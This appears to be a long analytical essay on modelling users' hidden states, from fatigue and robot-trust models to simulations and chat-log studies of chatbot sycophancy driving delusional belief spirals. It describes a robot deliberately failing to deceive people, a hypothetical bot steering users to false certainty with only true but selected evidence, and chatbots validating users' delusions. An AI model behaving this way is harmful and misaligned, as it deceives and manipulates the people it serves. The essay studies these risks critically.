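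SAFTE represents a person's capacity for mental work as a reservoir of 2,880 units. Each waking minute drains half a unit, so the train driver, if she started full, would end her shift with three quarters of it left. Sleep refills the reservoir at up to 4.4 units a minute, and faster when it is emptier. SAFTE then calculates a performance score, called effectiveness, from the reservoir level by adjusting for the time of day (performance peaks at about 20:00 and is worst at about 04:00) and subtracting up to 5% for grogginess in the first two hours after waking.

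The drain rate comes from an experiment in which people stayed awake for 72 hours and their performance on an arithmetic task fell by about 25% a day, or 1% an hour. In a second experiment, 66 people slept nine, seven, five or three hours a day for a week. Their performance on a simple reaction-time test fell by only about 0.5% per hour awake, and the time constant for recovery was roughly 1,300 minutes, compared with 375 in earlier work. Hursh and colleagues could not tell whether these differences came from the change of test or from something else, such as who took part.

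The week-long experiment also exposed an error in the model's structure. People who had slept three or five hours a day were still below their baseline after three full nights of recovery sleep, which SAFTE had not predicted. Its developers added a fourth process that changes the reservoir's capacity during long periods of short sleep. This process takes a week to show, so a 72-hour experiment could hardly have revealed it.

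Other models had the same trouble. Van Dongen (2004) compared six of them with experimental data and found that they predicted some scenarios fairly well but were less accurate for chronic short sleep. He took the similarity of their predictions as a sign that they share a common basis. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

### Testing the score against accidents

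Laboratory tests of arithmetic and reaction time differ from railroad work. In *Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules*, Hursh, Raslear and colleagues (2008) checked SAFTE against accidents. They collected the work histories of locomotive crews at five US railroads for the 30 days before each of 1,400 accidents, 400 with human causes and 1,000 with other causes. They then used SAFTE to score every half hour of work, more than a million in all, from the schedules alone. Nobody had measured how long the crews slept, so the model estimated it from their opportunities to sleep.

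Accidents with other causes served as the control, since a driver's tiredness should not affect whether a rail breaks. If both kinds of accident had been more likely at low scores, the likely explanation would have been something other than fatigue, such as heavier traffic at certain hours. Only the risk of accidents with human causes rose as scores fell, with a correlation of −0.93 across levels of effectiveness. That risk was higher than expected at every level below 90, and at scores of 50 or less these accidents were 65% more likely than chance. Such comparisons with risk in real work are rare, according to *Applying mathematical models to predict resident physician performance and alertness*.

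Regulators have accepted these models for limited purposes. The Federal Railroad Administration allows railroads to analyse work schedules with a model if it responds to lost sleep, recovery, grogginess and time of day as people do according to the scientific literature, and if it is sensitive to the risk of accidents with human causes. The agency has also applied this kind of test to a rival model, FAID, using 732 accidents with human causes and 1,944 others. In aviation, *Flight crew fatigue risk assessment for international flights* reports that the UK Civil Aviation Authority used the SAFE model as part of the evidence in deciding whether to repeal a rule. These uses require comparing schedules or rules across many workers, which a model of the average worker can do.

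Using a good score as proof that a particular crew is rested is riskier. *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores* compared scores from SAFTE's scheduling software with Brazilian aircrew's own fatigue ratings. The typical effectiveness score fell only from 97.8% at the bottom of a seven-point fatigue scale to 93.7% at the top. Under the railroad study's threshold of 90, the typical crew member reporting the most fatigue would still pass. Self-ratings have errors too, but the study is still a reason not to rule out serious fatigue from the scores alone.

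### Trust on a seven-point scale

A tired driver's hidden state depends mostly on sleep and time of day. Trust in a machine is a closer analogy for a chatbot user's state because it depends on what the machine does.

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, modelled people who watched a robot arm clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. As the robot reached for each object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The team gained one point if the robot moved a bottle, two for the can and three for the glass. If the robot dropped the can, the team lost four points, and if it dropped the glass, nine. Dropping a bottle lost no points. The team scored zero for any object the person picked up.

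The hidden state was the person's trust in the robot, on a scale from 1 to 7. In use, the robot would have to infer trust from whether the person stepped in. To fit the model, the researchers instead used data from 222 online participants, who answered four questions about their trust before the task and after each object. The robot cleared the table in a random order in half the trials and in one of several chosen orders in the rest. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in another.

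In the fitted transition model, the next trust level follows a normal distribution with mean α·θ + β, where θ is current trust. The values of α and β depend on the outcome, such as success with a bottle or failure with the glass. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or slipped slightly when the person stepped in. Failures reduced trust more when it was higher to begin with.

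The observation model links trust to what the person does. Trust determines b, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with the object in question. The chance that they let the robot continue is then

S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. For the glass, the expression in brackets is 12b − 9. Putting in some values of b shows how the stakes matter.

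| Person's estimate that the robot will succeed | Lets it move a bottle | Lets it move the can | Lets it move the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

The robot can learn a great deal about a person's trust from their response to the glass, but little from their response to the bottle, which they will probably let it take whether or not they trust it. As before, some signs are uninformative, but here the robot can choose an action that will produce a better one.

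The evidence for including trust in the model is weak. A version without trust, in which b never changes, fitted people's choices with a log-likelihood of −156.40, and the version with trust reached −153.37 (closer to zero is better). But the version with trust has at least three more parameters. Akaike's information criterion, a standard correction for extra parameters, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each, which removes nearly all of the improvement. Chen and colleagues attribute the modest fit of both versions to large differences between users.

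### What happened when the model controlled the robot

Chen and colleagues then used the fitted model to choose the order in which the robot cleared the table. The robot moved the bottles first and left the glass until trust had grown. A comparison robot, which ignored trust, started with the glass because it was worth the most. The robot never failed in these tests, so every intervention lost points.

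In an online test with 201 new participants, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass when the robot used the trust model. In a test with 20 people and a real robot, the reductions were 100% and 71%. Scores were significantly higher in both tests. Neither test included a robot that always started with the bottles without estimating trust, so the results support starting with the bottles more strongly than they support estimating trust.

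One group stepped in much less than the other, but average trust did not differ significantly between them. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to timing, because an early success raised trust more than a later one, but the fitted transition model has no term for timing. The robot did well even though its model was wrong in a way the experiment could detect, so a controller's good results do not establish that its user model is accurate.

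In a further simulation, the robot had a 90% chance of failing with the glass and could also fail on purpose. It reached for the can first, to see whether the person would step in. If they did not, it inferred that their trust was too high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that they would take over when it reached for the glass. This policy scored better on average than one that maximised trust (−1.36 against −1.65). Lowering the person's trust was the right aim, but the robot did it through deception, which the points system did not penalise.

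In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) let the machine influence trust more gently, by changing how much it explained. In their online game, a robot scouted buildings for gunmen and advised the participant to wear light or heavy armour before going in. Searching took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but anyone in light armour who met a gunman lost another 20 seconds. Participants did not know that the robot was right 70% of the time. The robot could report only its conclusion, add a sensor reading, or add both the reading and seven thermal images.

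Always obeying the robot was a poor strategy. Gunmen were in half the buildings, so a participant who did this would average eight seconds per building, while one who always wore heavy armour would average seven. Participants could benefit from the robot only if they could tell when it was wrong.

The model has two hidden states, trust and workload, each either low or high. Three inputs affect them: the robot's advice, whether its last advice was right, and how much it explains. The two visible signs are whether the participant follows the advice and how long they take to decide. Akash and colleagues fitted the model to 196 people, each of whom searched 15 buildings at each level of explanation, in random order.

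According to the fitted model, 87% of participants began with high trust. When the robot advised heavy armour, people moved into high trust or stayed there with a probability above 91%, presumably because following the advice delayed them by at most four seconds. In most situations, the fullest explanation was the most likely to move people from high trust to low, since it let them catch the robot's mistakes. Decisions took an average of 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload.

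People with high trust followed the advice 97.9% of the time, and people with low trust rejected it 99.7% of the time. A single refusal at the start cuts the estimated chance of high trust from 87% to 13%. This makes the state easy to track, but "trust" in this model means little more than having just agreed with the robot. A participant who studied the thermal images and independently reached the robot's conclusion would count as trusting it. Akash and colleagues assumed that trust drives agreement and did not compare their estimates with participants' own reports, a comparison that Chen and colleagues' questionnaire would have allowed.

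Akash and colleagues then had the model choose the level of explanation for each building, in two further experiments with 100 and 97 people. They tried three settings that weighted accuracy and speed differently. Always giving the full explanation still produced the most accurate decisions, and giving less explanation produced faster ones. All three settings fell in between on both measures, so the model was useful for trading accuracy against speed but not for improving accuracy beyond what full explanation achieved. The model was also fitted to data from missions in which the level of explanation never changed, whereas in these experiments it sometimes changed rapidly. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out any effect of the switching itself.

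Both groups designed the machine to maximise a total score. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) keeps the hidden trust state and the seven-point scale but plans the robot's movements to satisfy a formal specification, which is closer to a safety claim than a total score is.

### Trust in AI as a decision to stop checking

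Small differences in how people revise their trust can determine how much they end up trusting a system. In *Trust dynamics and user attitudes on recommendation errors*, Pelta, Verdegay and colleagues (2020) simulated 100 people whom a recommender advised to visit or avoid a bar that comfortably held 60. Good advice raised a person's trust by 0.05, and bad advice lowered it by some multiple of that. With a multiple of 1.4 or less, everybody came to trust the recommender completely in all 100 runs. At 1.5 this happened in 60 runs, at 1.6 in three, and at 1.7 in none within the 5,000 rounds allowed. Measuring the multiple to within 10% would therefore not be enough to predict which of these outcomes would occur. The simulation used no human data, and real trust may not fall by a fixed amount after each error, since Chen and colleagues saw bigger falls when trust was higher.

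The more recent *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust by observable behaviour. A user trusts an AI system to the extent that they have stopped monitoring it, for example by no longer verifying a language model's answers. Checking takes effort, so one strategy in the model is to check every round until the system has behaved safely for a set number of rounds in a row, and then to check only occasionally. Over 100 rounds, a user who checks the first three and then one in ten at random does about 13% as much checking as a user who checks every round.

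Users and developers both drift towards the strategies that benefit them most. Bashir and colleagues find three stable outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, popular unsafe systems, and popular safe systems. The third requires that the penalty for an unsafe system exceed the extra cost of making it safe, and that checking be easy enough for users to keep doing some of it.

These results describe populations under assumed payoffs, and the model is not fitted to data. It also gives developers only two strategies, safe throughout or unsafe throughout, so a user who checks from the start finds out at once which one the developer chose. The model doesn't cover an assistant that answers reliably for a month and then begins to mislead a user who has stopped checking. That case may matter most in long conversations with a chatbot.

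### Why researchers could fit these models

Fatigue and trust are no easier to observe than dependence or distress, but the experimenters could estimate their models because they controlled the input. They decided who slept three hours and who slept nine, when the robot failed, and how much it explained. If the robot had explained more only to people who already seemed doubtful, explanation would have been correlated with low trust, and nobody could have told which caused which. Chat logs have this problem because an assistant's replies depend on what the user has just written.

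The tasks were also narrow. Chen and colleagues' participants had two options and five objects, and Akash and colleagues' had two kinds of armour and 15 buildings per mission, so a few hundred people could cover most of what might happen. The outcomes were definite and measurable, such as a sum, a reaction time, a broken glass or a train accident, so Hursh and colleagues could see that the constants had changed between the two sleep experiments. A chatbot user can write anything and may not reach a harmful state for weeks, and the outcome is usually a matter of clinical judgement.

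### Good averages and unusual people

Even under these conditions, the models describe people on average. In sleep-deprivation experiments, some people deteriorate far more than others after the same night awake, and the same people tend to do so again when the experiment is repeated. *Predicting individual differences in response to sleep loss* reports that an existing fatigue model explained 13.8% of the variance in performance, and that adding measures sensitive to individual differences raised this to 35.7%.

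If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, explaining 13.8% of the variance makes the range of likely scores for one person only 7% narrower than with no model. Explaining 35.7% makes it 20% narrower. The railroad study's correlation of −0.93 corresponds to 86% of the variance, but that is variance between levels of the score, each pooled over many crews. Pooling averages out the differences between drivers, so the same model can fit pooled data closely and still predict individuals poorly.

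The gap matters for any claim of safety. A driver who starts at a score of 100 and loses 1% of it an hour reaches 70 in 30 hours, while one who loses 1.5% an hour reaches it in 20. Testing ten thousand more drivers would give a very precise estimate of the average rate but would not change the second driver's rate. A bound that protects her needs a user set wide enough to include her rate, and that width can't be determined from the average.

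Ordinary good practice in fitting a model can make this worse. Akash and colleagues assumed that one model would fit everyone, and they excluded 25 of their 221 participants because each took more than about 40 seconds on at least one response. They suspected that these people were not paying attention, and excluding them is sensible for estimating typical behaviour. But in the model, slow responses also indicate high workload. If some of the 25 were overwhelmed rather than inattentive, the researchers removed people whom a safety bound would most need to cover.

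## A rational user who can still be led to a false belief

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether a chatbot can make even a perfectly rational user, who revises her opinions by Bayes' rule, certain of something false. If it can, they argue, nobody should be surprised when it happens to real people. Their user is hypothetical, and unlike the researchers who modelled fatigue and trust, they use no measurements of real users.

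The paper studies sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user says. Training on users' ratings encourages it, because people tend to rate agreeable replies highly. Many people suspect that sycophancy played a role in cases like Allan Brooks's. A group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases.

### One exchange in four steps

The user is unsure about a claim, for example that vaccines are dangerous. The claim is false. The hidden state is the probability she gives it, called her belief below. (This is her own opinion, not the assistant's state estimate.) Each exchange has four steps:

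1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random according to her belief. If she gives the claim 60%, she asserts it six times in ten and denies it four times in ten.
2. The bot privately collects some items of evidence, such as the day's headlines. In the simulations there are two, and each either supports the claim or opposes it.
3. The bot reports one item to the user, truthfully or not.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule and carries it into the next exchange.

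In step 3, the bot follows one of two rules. Under the impartial rule, it picks an item at random and reports it truthfully. Under the sycophantic rule, it gives the reply, true or not, that most raises her confidence in the opinion she just voiced. It uses the sycophantic rule with probability π and the impartial rule otherwise, so π measures how sycophantic it is. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite tests that put π between 50% and 70% for leading models.

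The sycophant supports whatever the user says, including that vaccines are safe. A catastrophic delusional spiral occurs if her confidence in the false claim enters the harmful set (99% or more) within the safety horizon (100 exchanges).

### Twelve confirmations

In the simulations, an item supports the claim with probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false. A supporting item therefore multiplies the user's odds on the claim by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and an opposing item multiplies them by 2/3. One of each cancels out, so only the net number of confirmations, n, matters. A user who starts at 50% has

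odds = 1.5ⁿ and belief = 1.5ⁿ/(1 + 1.5ⁿ)

| Net confirmations | Belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 11 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 99.2% |

Her confidence passes 99% at the twelfth net confirmation. This calculation assumes she believes the bot is impartial, as Chandra and colleagues' "naive" user does.

If the bot really is impartial, she is unlikely to be misled. Because the claim is false, only two items in five support it. By the standard formula for a random walk, her chance of ever seeing 12 more items for the claim than against it is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%, however long the conversation lasts.

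### Steering with true statements

Suppose somebody builds a bot to promote the false claim but allows it to report only true items. This steering bot, which does not come from Chandra and colleagues, reports a supporting item whenever it has one. Both of its items oppose the claim in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of exchanges, so it has a supporting item in the other 64%.

The net count therefore rises by one in 64% of exchanges and falls by one in 36%, an average gain of 0.28 per exchange. It reaches 12 after about 43 exchanges on average. By this calculation, more than 95% of naive users reach 99% confidence in the false claim within 100 exchanges, without reading a false statement.

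A rule against false statements restricts a bot less when the bot knows more. Two items give it little choice, but with five it would have a true supporting item in 92% of exchanges, and with ten, in 99.4%.

A sycophant restricted to true items is less dangerous because it favors the claim only when the user does. Suppose it always flatters. After she asserts the claim, it can report a supporting item 64% of the time. After she denies the claim, it reports an opposing item unless both items support the claim, which happens 16% of the time. A user who is 50% confident in the claim therefore sees support for it in 40% of exchanges, the same as with an impartial bot. At 80% confidence, she sees support in 54%.

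On average, the evidence she sees moves her back towards the truth if her confidence in the falsehood is below 71%, and further from it if her confidence is above 71%. Three net confirmations at the start are enough to take her past this threshold. The same calculation gives the threshold for other levels of sycophancy.

| Sycophancy (π) | Tipping point, bot may invent evidence | Tipping point, true items only |
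|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none |
| 30% | 73% | none |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 54% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

"None" means that even a user who is nearly certain of the false belief moves back towards the truth on average. The truth rule raises the tipping point, and removes it when sycophancy is mild. But a tipping point remains at sycophancy rates between 50% and 70%, the range Chandra and colleagues cite for leading models. If a factual bot always flatters, about 15% of naive users eventually pass 99% confidence in the false belief, compared with 0.8% for an impartial bot.

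### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They tested a bot that may hallucinate (invent evidence) and a factual one, and paired each with a naive user and an "informed" one. The informed user knows how the sycophantic rule works but not how often the bot uses it. She starts by treating every level as equally likely, then learns about the bot and the claim together.

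| Bot | User | Levels at which spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinating | Naive | 0.1 and above |
| Factual | Naive | 0.1 and above |
| Hallucinating | Informed | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Factual | Informed | 0.2 and above |

The worst case was the hallucinating bot that always flattered users. Half of its naive users became certain of the false claim and the other half became just as certain of the truth, because its replies carried no information about the world. The model's numbers imply that about 74% of users end up certain of whichever side they voiced first.

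To separate flattery from error, the researchers also tested a bot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said. Naive users spiralled less often with this bot than with the flattering one at every level above zero, because random errors don't depend on the user's opinion and so don't amplify an early mistake.

Informed users did much better than naive ones. With the hallucinating bot, their rate of spiralling fell once sycophancy reached 0.6, because they could spot such heavy flattery and discount it. The factual bot's sycophancy was harder to spot, and this bot misled informed users more often than the hallucinating bot did. Informing users and making the bot truthful can therefore work against each other, because a truthful sycophant misleads trusting users less often but wary users more often.

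These comparisons show that an effect exists but not that it is large, because with a baseline below 1%, samples of 10,000 are big enough to detect a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point. Chandra and colleagues describe some of the increases for the protected users as small, and correctly add that a small increase could still affect many people. But they chose the parameters for plausibility, so the simulated rates do not estimate how often real users spiral.

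Probability theory also limits how often the informed user can be misled. If her understanding of the bot is correct, she is wrong at most once in every 100 times she reaches 99% confidence. So for every case in which she becomes that confident of a false claim, there must be at least 99 in which she becomes that confident of a true one. Since she started at 50%, her chance of a catastrophic spiral when the claim is false is at most 1 in 99, or about 1%. This is an average over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible, and the rate at a particular level can be higher.

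The naive user has no such protection, because she has the wrong model of the bot. "Even ideal Bayesians" therefore covers two different findings. A user who reasons correctly from a false assumption fails often, while one who understands what she is dealing with still fails, but rarely. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* adds to the confusion, since the results come from simulations with particular settings rather than from a general proof.

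### Why a truth rule does not bound the effect

A requirement that every reply be true is an output specification, and a fact-checker could enforce it one reply at a time. The steering bot passes every such check and still leads nearly all its naive users into the harmful set. An impartial bot protects its user by choosing items without regard to her opinion or to which side each item favours. No single reply can show whether a bot chooses this way, because both bots might report the same headline on the same day.

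Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested the effect of selection on 557 people. Each participant saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it, and a bot running on GPT-5.1 supplied more sequences. Three versions of the bot had instructions to use only sequences that obeyed the true rule, so they differed only in which of those sequences they chose. A fourth had no instructions about choosing sequences.

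| How the bot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guessed "numbers going up by two" might see 8, 10, 12 from the first bot, which is a valid example but doesn't help them find the rule. The random sequences were the closest thing to impartial evidence, and they worked best by a wide margin. The difference in discovery between the first two rows was not statistically significant. More people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random condition (16.1%, compared with 1.8% for the bot that fitted their guesses), but this could hardly explain a 66-point difference. The task had low stakes and took about five minutes, so the result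 supports the mechanism but not any estimate of how strongly a real conviction would grow.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that, over many exchanges, a theoretical sycophant can make individual users certain of one side or the other while the average belief over all users stays where it began. This sycophant draws its evidence at random from what the user's stated hypothesis predicts, instead of picking the most flattering item. With Chandra and colleagues' likelihoods, a user at 60% then rises to 69% in 52% of exchanges and falls to 50% in the other 48%. Those outcomes still average 60%, so a survey that reported only average belief would find no effect.

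Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. When standard GPT-4o argued in favour, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told the same model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, belief still rose, but by 4.55 points. Arguing against the theories under the same instruction lowered belief by 11.0 points.

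The truth instruction therefore removed about two-thirds of the harmful effect. Part of this reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. Despite the instruction, a fact-checking model rated 5.9% of the claims false. But belief still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, so false claims do not seem to account for the whole effect.

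Costello and colleagues distinguish the truth of each statement from the truth of the conclusion they support. GPT-5.2, one of the newer models they tested, seems to have followed the second standard. Although it was told to promote the conspiracy theories and allowed to invent evidence, it argued against them in most conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Requiring true conclusions looks more promising than requiring true statements, but it works only where the assistant can recognise a false conclusion. Widely debunked conspiracy theories are easy to recognise as false, but Brooks's mathematics was new, and ChatGPT kept assuring him that it was sound.

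Requiring the assistant to include the evidence on both sides would not be enough either, because it could still slant how it presents that evidence. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested twelve model configurations on 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. The models received either a neutral instruction or the role of working for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. Models with a goal left out hardly any more of the unfavourable facts, but they moved the favourable facts forward and described the evidence in more flattering terms. The share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. A check for truth and completeness would have missed these changes. Their effect on belief is unknown, because the study had no human readers.

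### Is an ideal reasoner the most robust user?

Chandra and colleagues call their ideal user a theoretical upper bound on how robust humans can be, but this is not true in general, because there are simple ways to spiral less often than she does. If it were true, we could use the model to draw conclusions about every real user without measuring them.

A user who ignores the chatbot stays at 50% forever, so she learns nothing but never spirals. A less extreme user might treat each item as weaker evidence than it appears and multiply her odds by 1.2 instead of 1.5. She would then need 26 net confirmations to pass 99%, and the steering bot would take about 93 exchanges on average to supply them, instead of 43. Bayes' rule makes the best use of evidence if the user's assumptions about its source are correct. If those assumptions are wrong, a user who updates less than the rule prescribes can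 be safer than one who follows it.

Forgetting also protects the user. The ideal user never forgets, so her belief has a persistence of 1, in the sense used for the invented model of dependence. If her conviction, measured as the logarithm of the odds, instead faded by a tenth between exchanges, even an unbroken series of confirmations would raise her confidence no higher than 98.3%, and she would never enter the harmful set.

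The ideal user also has few options. She can't ask for both headlines, demand the strongest evidence against her view or consult anyone else. Brooks escaped by describing his discovery to a different chatbot, which the model does not allow. A rational person who suspected flattery would surely try something similar.

In other respects, real people are worse off than the model's rational user. Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, both suspected their chatbots of flattery but continued anyway. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who notice sycophancy accept it or even like it. People also differ in how easily they are persuaded. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the most persuadable quarter of participants shifted more than twice as far as the least persuadable quarter, and those who already trusted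 AI shifted more. The model has only one hidden state, so it cannot represent how lost sleep and isolation might weaken the user's judgement.

The ideal user is therefore better treated as one candidate in a user set. Her case disproves the claim that only careless or irrational people can spiral, a claim that would put the responsibility on users. However, her rate of harm is not necessarily a minimum for everyone else.

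### Beliefs that settle short of certainty

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, build a model in which belief does fade. Let L be the logarithm of the user's odds on the false claim, so that L = 0 means 50%. For a user with no prior leaning, and with no outside evidence,

dL/dt = a·L − r·(eᴸ − e⁻ᴸ)

The first term pushes her further in whichever direction she already leans. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the bot echoes her and how much she likes flattery. The second term pulls her back towards 50%, at a rate set by r. If a is below 2r, she always returns to 50%. If a is above 2r, 50% becomes unstable and she settles on one side or the other.

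The size of the effect differs greatly from that in the Bayesian model. With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. The resting points are 32% and 68% at a = 1.1, and 10% and 90% at a = 2. Holding a user at 99% would require flattery almost eleven times as strong as the threshold. Whether a sycophant can produce near-certainty or only a firm opinion therefore depends on how quickly conviction fades, which neither group measured. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) takes up the related task of fitting a model to real chat logs.

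The two models also differ on informed users. Ghosh and colleagues represent such a user by setting her taste for flattery to about zero, which makes *a* about zero too, so she is safe by assumption. Chandra and colleagues work out what she would infer from the replies and find that some risk remains. In both models, though, truthful replies can still put a user at risk. A bot that selects genuine evidence to match the user's leaning adds to *a* in the equation, so accurate sources can still carry her over the threshold.

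Both models treat the bot's sycophancy as fixed. According to *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), a later paper by Ghosh and colleagues, an extension by Gallacher lets it rise and fall with the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral. *Teacher Knows It Best* connects the users to one another. In its simulations, a network of users who influenced each other kept the false belief until the researchers gave some of the best-connected members accurate information. The simulations assume that these members ignore everyone else's opinion and move towards the truth at a constant speed. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and real friends may not fit it. Brooks's friend of twenty years, for example, answered a screenshot with encouragement.

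## A model of mutual influence fitted to real chat logs

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Ashish Mehta, Jared Moore and colleagues estimated something close to the missing quantity, the rate at which a false conviction fades. They used the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, and the researchers then fitted a model in which each endorsing message temporarily makes later ones more likely.

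### Nineteen users and their logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes the logs. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others had appeared in news stories. Allan Brooks helped the researchers find participants. About half of the logs involve pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involve the idea that the chatbot is sentient. One participant died by suicide. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o.

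The collection holds 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from very few people. The influence model uses 390,447 of these messages. One participant's log makes up 31% of the messages, two participants' logs make up nearly half, and the smallest log has 125 messages. Everyone in the sample reported harm, so the logs can't show how these users differ from people who chat just as much without being harmed. For the same reason, the fitted influences may well be stronger than those in an ordinary conversation.

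A message counts as endorsing a delusion if it seems to express sincere belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. Fiction, jokes and common religious beliefs don't count. By this standard, 27,677 of the users' messages (15.3%) and 59,822 of the chatbots' messages (28.6%) endorsed a delusion.

To check the labels, the researchers compared them with the majority verdict of three human raters on 560 messages, 20 for each of the 28 behaviours tracked. The language model agreed with the humans 77.9% of the time. Only 40 of those messages concern the two labels that the influence model uses. Of the 20 user messages checked for endorsing a delusion, the language model flagged 12. The human majority agreed with eight of those flags and found two more cases that the language model had missed. Twelve messages are far too few for a reliable error rate, but if a third of the flags on users'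 messages were wrong, about 5% of all user messages would be wrongly flagged.

Moore and colleagues also report that after a user expresses romantic interest in the chatbot, the chatbot is 7.4 times more likely than usual to express romantic interest in its next three messages. Users expressed delusions less often than usual after expressing romantic interest. "Usual" means the rate across all 19 logs, so the ratio partly reflects that some people engaged in long romantic role-play and others didn't. It also describes how the chatbot responds to the user, so it is not an estimate of how strongly a chatbot affects a person. This matters because a planner described later uses figures from these logs for its calibration.

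### Four pathways

The influence model has four pathways: from the chatbot to the user, from the user to the chatbot, from the chatbot to itself, and from the user to themselves. Each has a hidden state z, which works like a running total of recent endorsing messages. For the user's message number t in a conversation, the model gives the logarithm of the odds that it endorses a delusion:

log-odds(t) = α + β·z(t) + β′·z′(t)

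The baseline α applies when nobody has endorsed anything yet. The second term is the chatbot's influence on the user, and the third is the influence of the user's own earlier messages. A second equation of the same form, with its own baseline and two pathways, covers the chatbot's messages. Each running total follows the rule

z(t) = e^(−λ)·(z(t−1) + u(t)), with z(0) = 0

On the chatbot-to-user pathway, the impulse u(t) is the number of endorsing messages the chatbot has sent since the user's previous message. On the user's own pathway, u(t) is 1 if the user's previous message endorsed a delusion and 0 otherwise. The decay rate λ determines how much of the total remains from one message to the next, so e^(−λ) corresponds to persistence in the invented model of dependence.

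These states are hidden in a weaker sense than fatigue or trust. The rule has no disturbance term, so anyone with the labels and parameters can compute z exactly instead of estimating it from indirect signs. The model also has an unusual time step of one message from whichever party the pathway affects, so it treats a user who replies within a minute the same as one who sleeps for eight hours first.

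The table gives the average estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show the boost, in log-odds, that one endorsing message gives to the next message on its pathway, and the sum of its boosts to all later messages.

| Pathway | Strength β | Decay rate λ | Boost to next message | Total boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.27 (0.98 to 1.55) | 0.87 (0.85 to 0.89) | 0.53 | 0.92 |
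| User to chatbot | 2.57 (−3.16 to 8.31) | 1.48 (1.45 to 1.50) | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.24 (1.06 to 1.41) | 0.27 (0.27 to 0.27) | 0.95 | 4.00 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.22) | 0.29 (0.28 to 0.30) | 0.76 | 3.00 |

The average baseline is −2.87 for users (−3.37 to −2.37) and −2.56 for chatbots (−2.91 to −2.21). These correspond to probabilities of 5.4% and 7.2%. A boost of 0.53 multiplies the odds by 1.7, so one endorsing reply raises the chance that an average user's next message endorses a delusion from 5.4% to 8.8%.

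*The Dynamics of Delusion* describes users' influence on chatbots as strong but short-lived, and chatbots' influence on users as weaker but longer-lasting. The estimated strengths are 2.57 for users' influence and 1.27 for chatbots', but the boosts are nearly equal by the time they reach the next message, at 0.59 and 0.53. This is because the rule for z shrinks each impulse before it first acts, by 77% in the user-to-chatbot pathway. The paper also describes all four pathways as significant, but the interval for the user-to-chatbot strength runs from −3.16 to 8.31, which includes zero. The other three estimates are much more certain.

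### Does the chatbot influence the user at all?

To test for influence in both directions, the researchers removed the chatbot-to-user pathway and refitted the model. The log-likelihood fell from −128,601.92 to −130,105.75, and twice the difference is 3,007.66. The smaller model has three fewer parameters, so if the pathway made no difference, this value would exceed 7.8 only about one time in 20.

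This is overwhelming evidence that the chatbot's earlier messages help predict the user's next one, but the improvement in prediction is small. Averaged over 180,921 user messages, the full model gives what the user actually did a probability about 0.8% higher, in relative terms, than the smaller model does.

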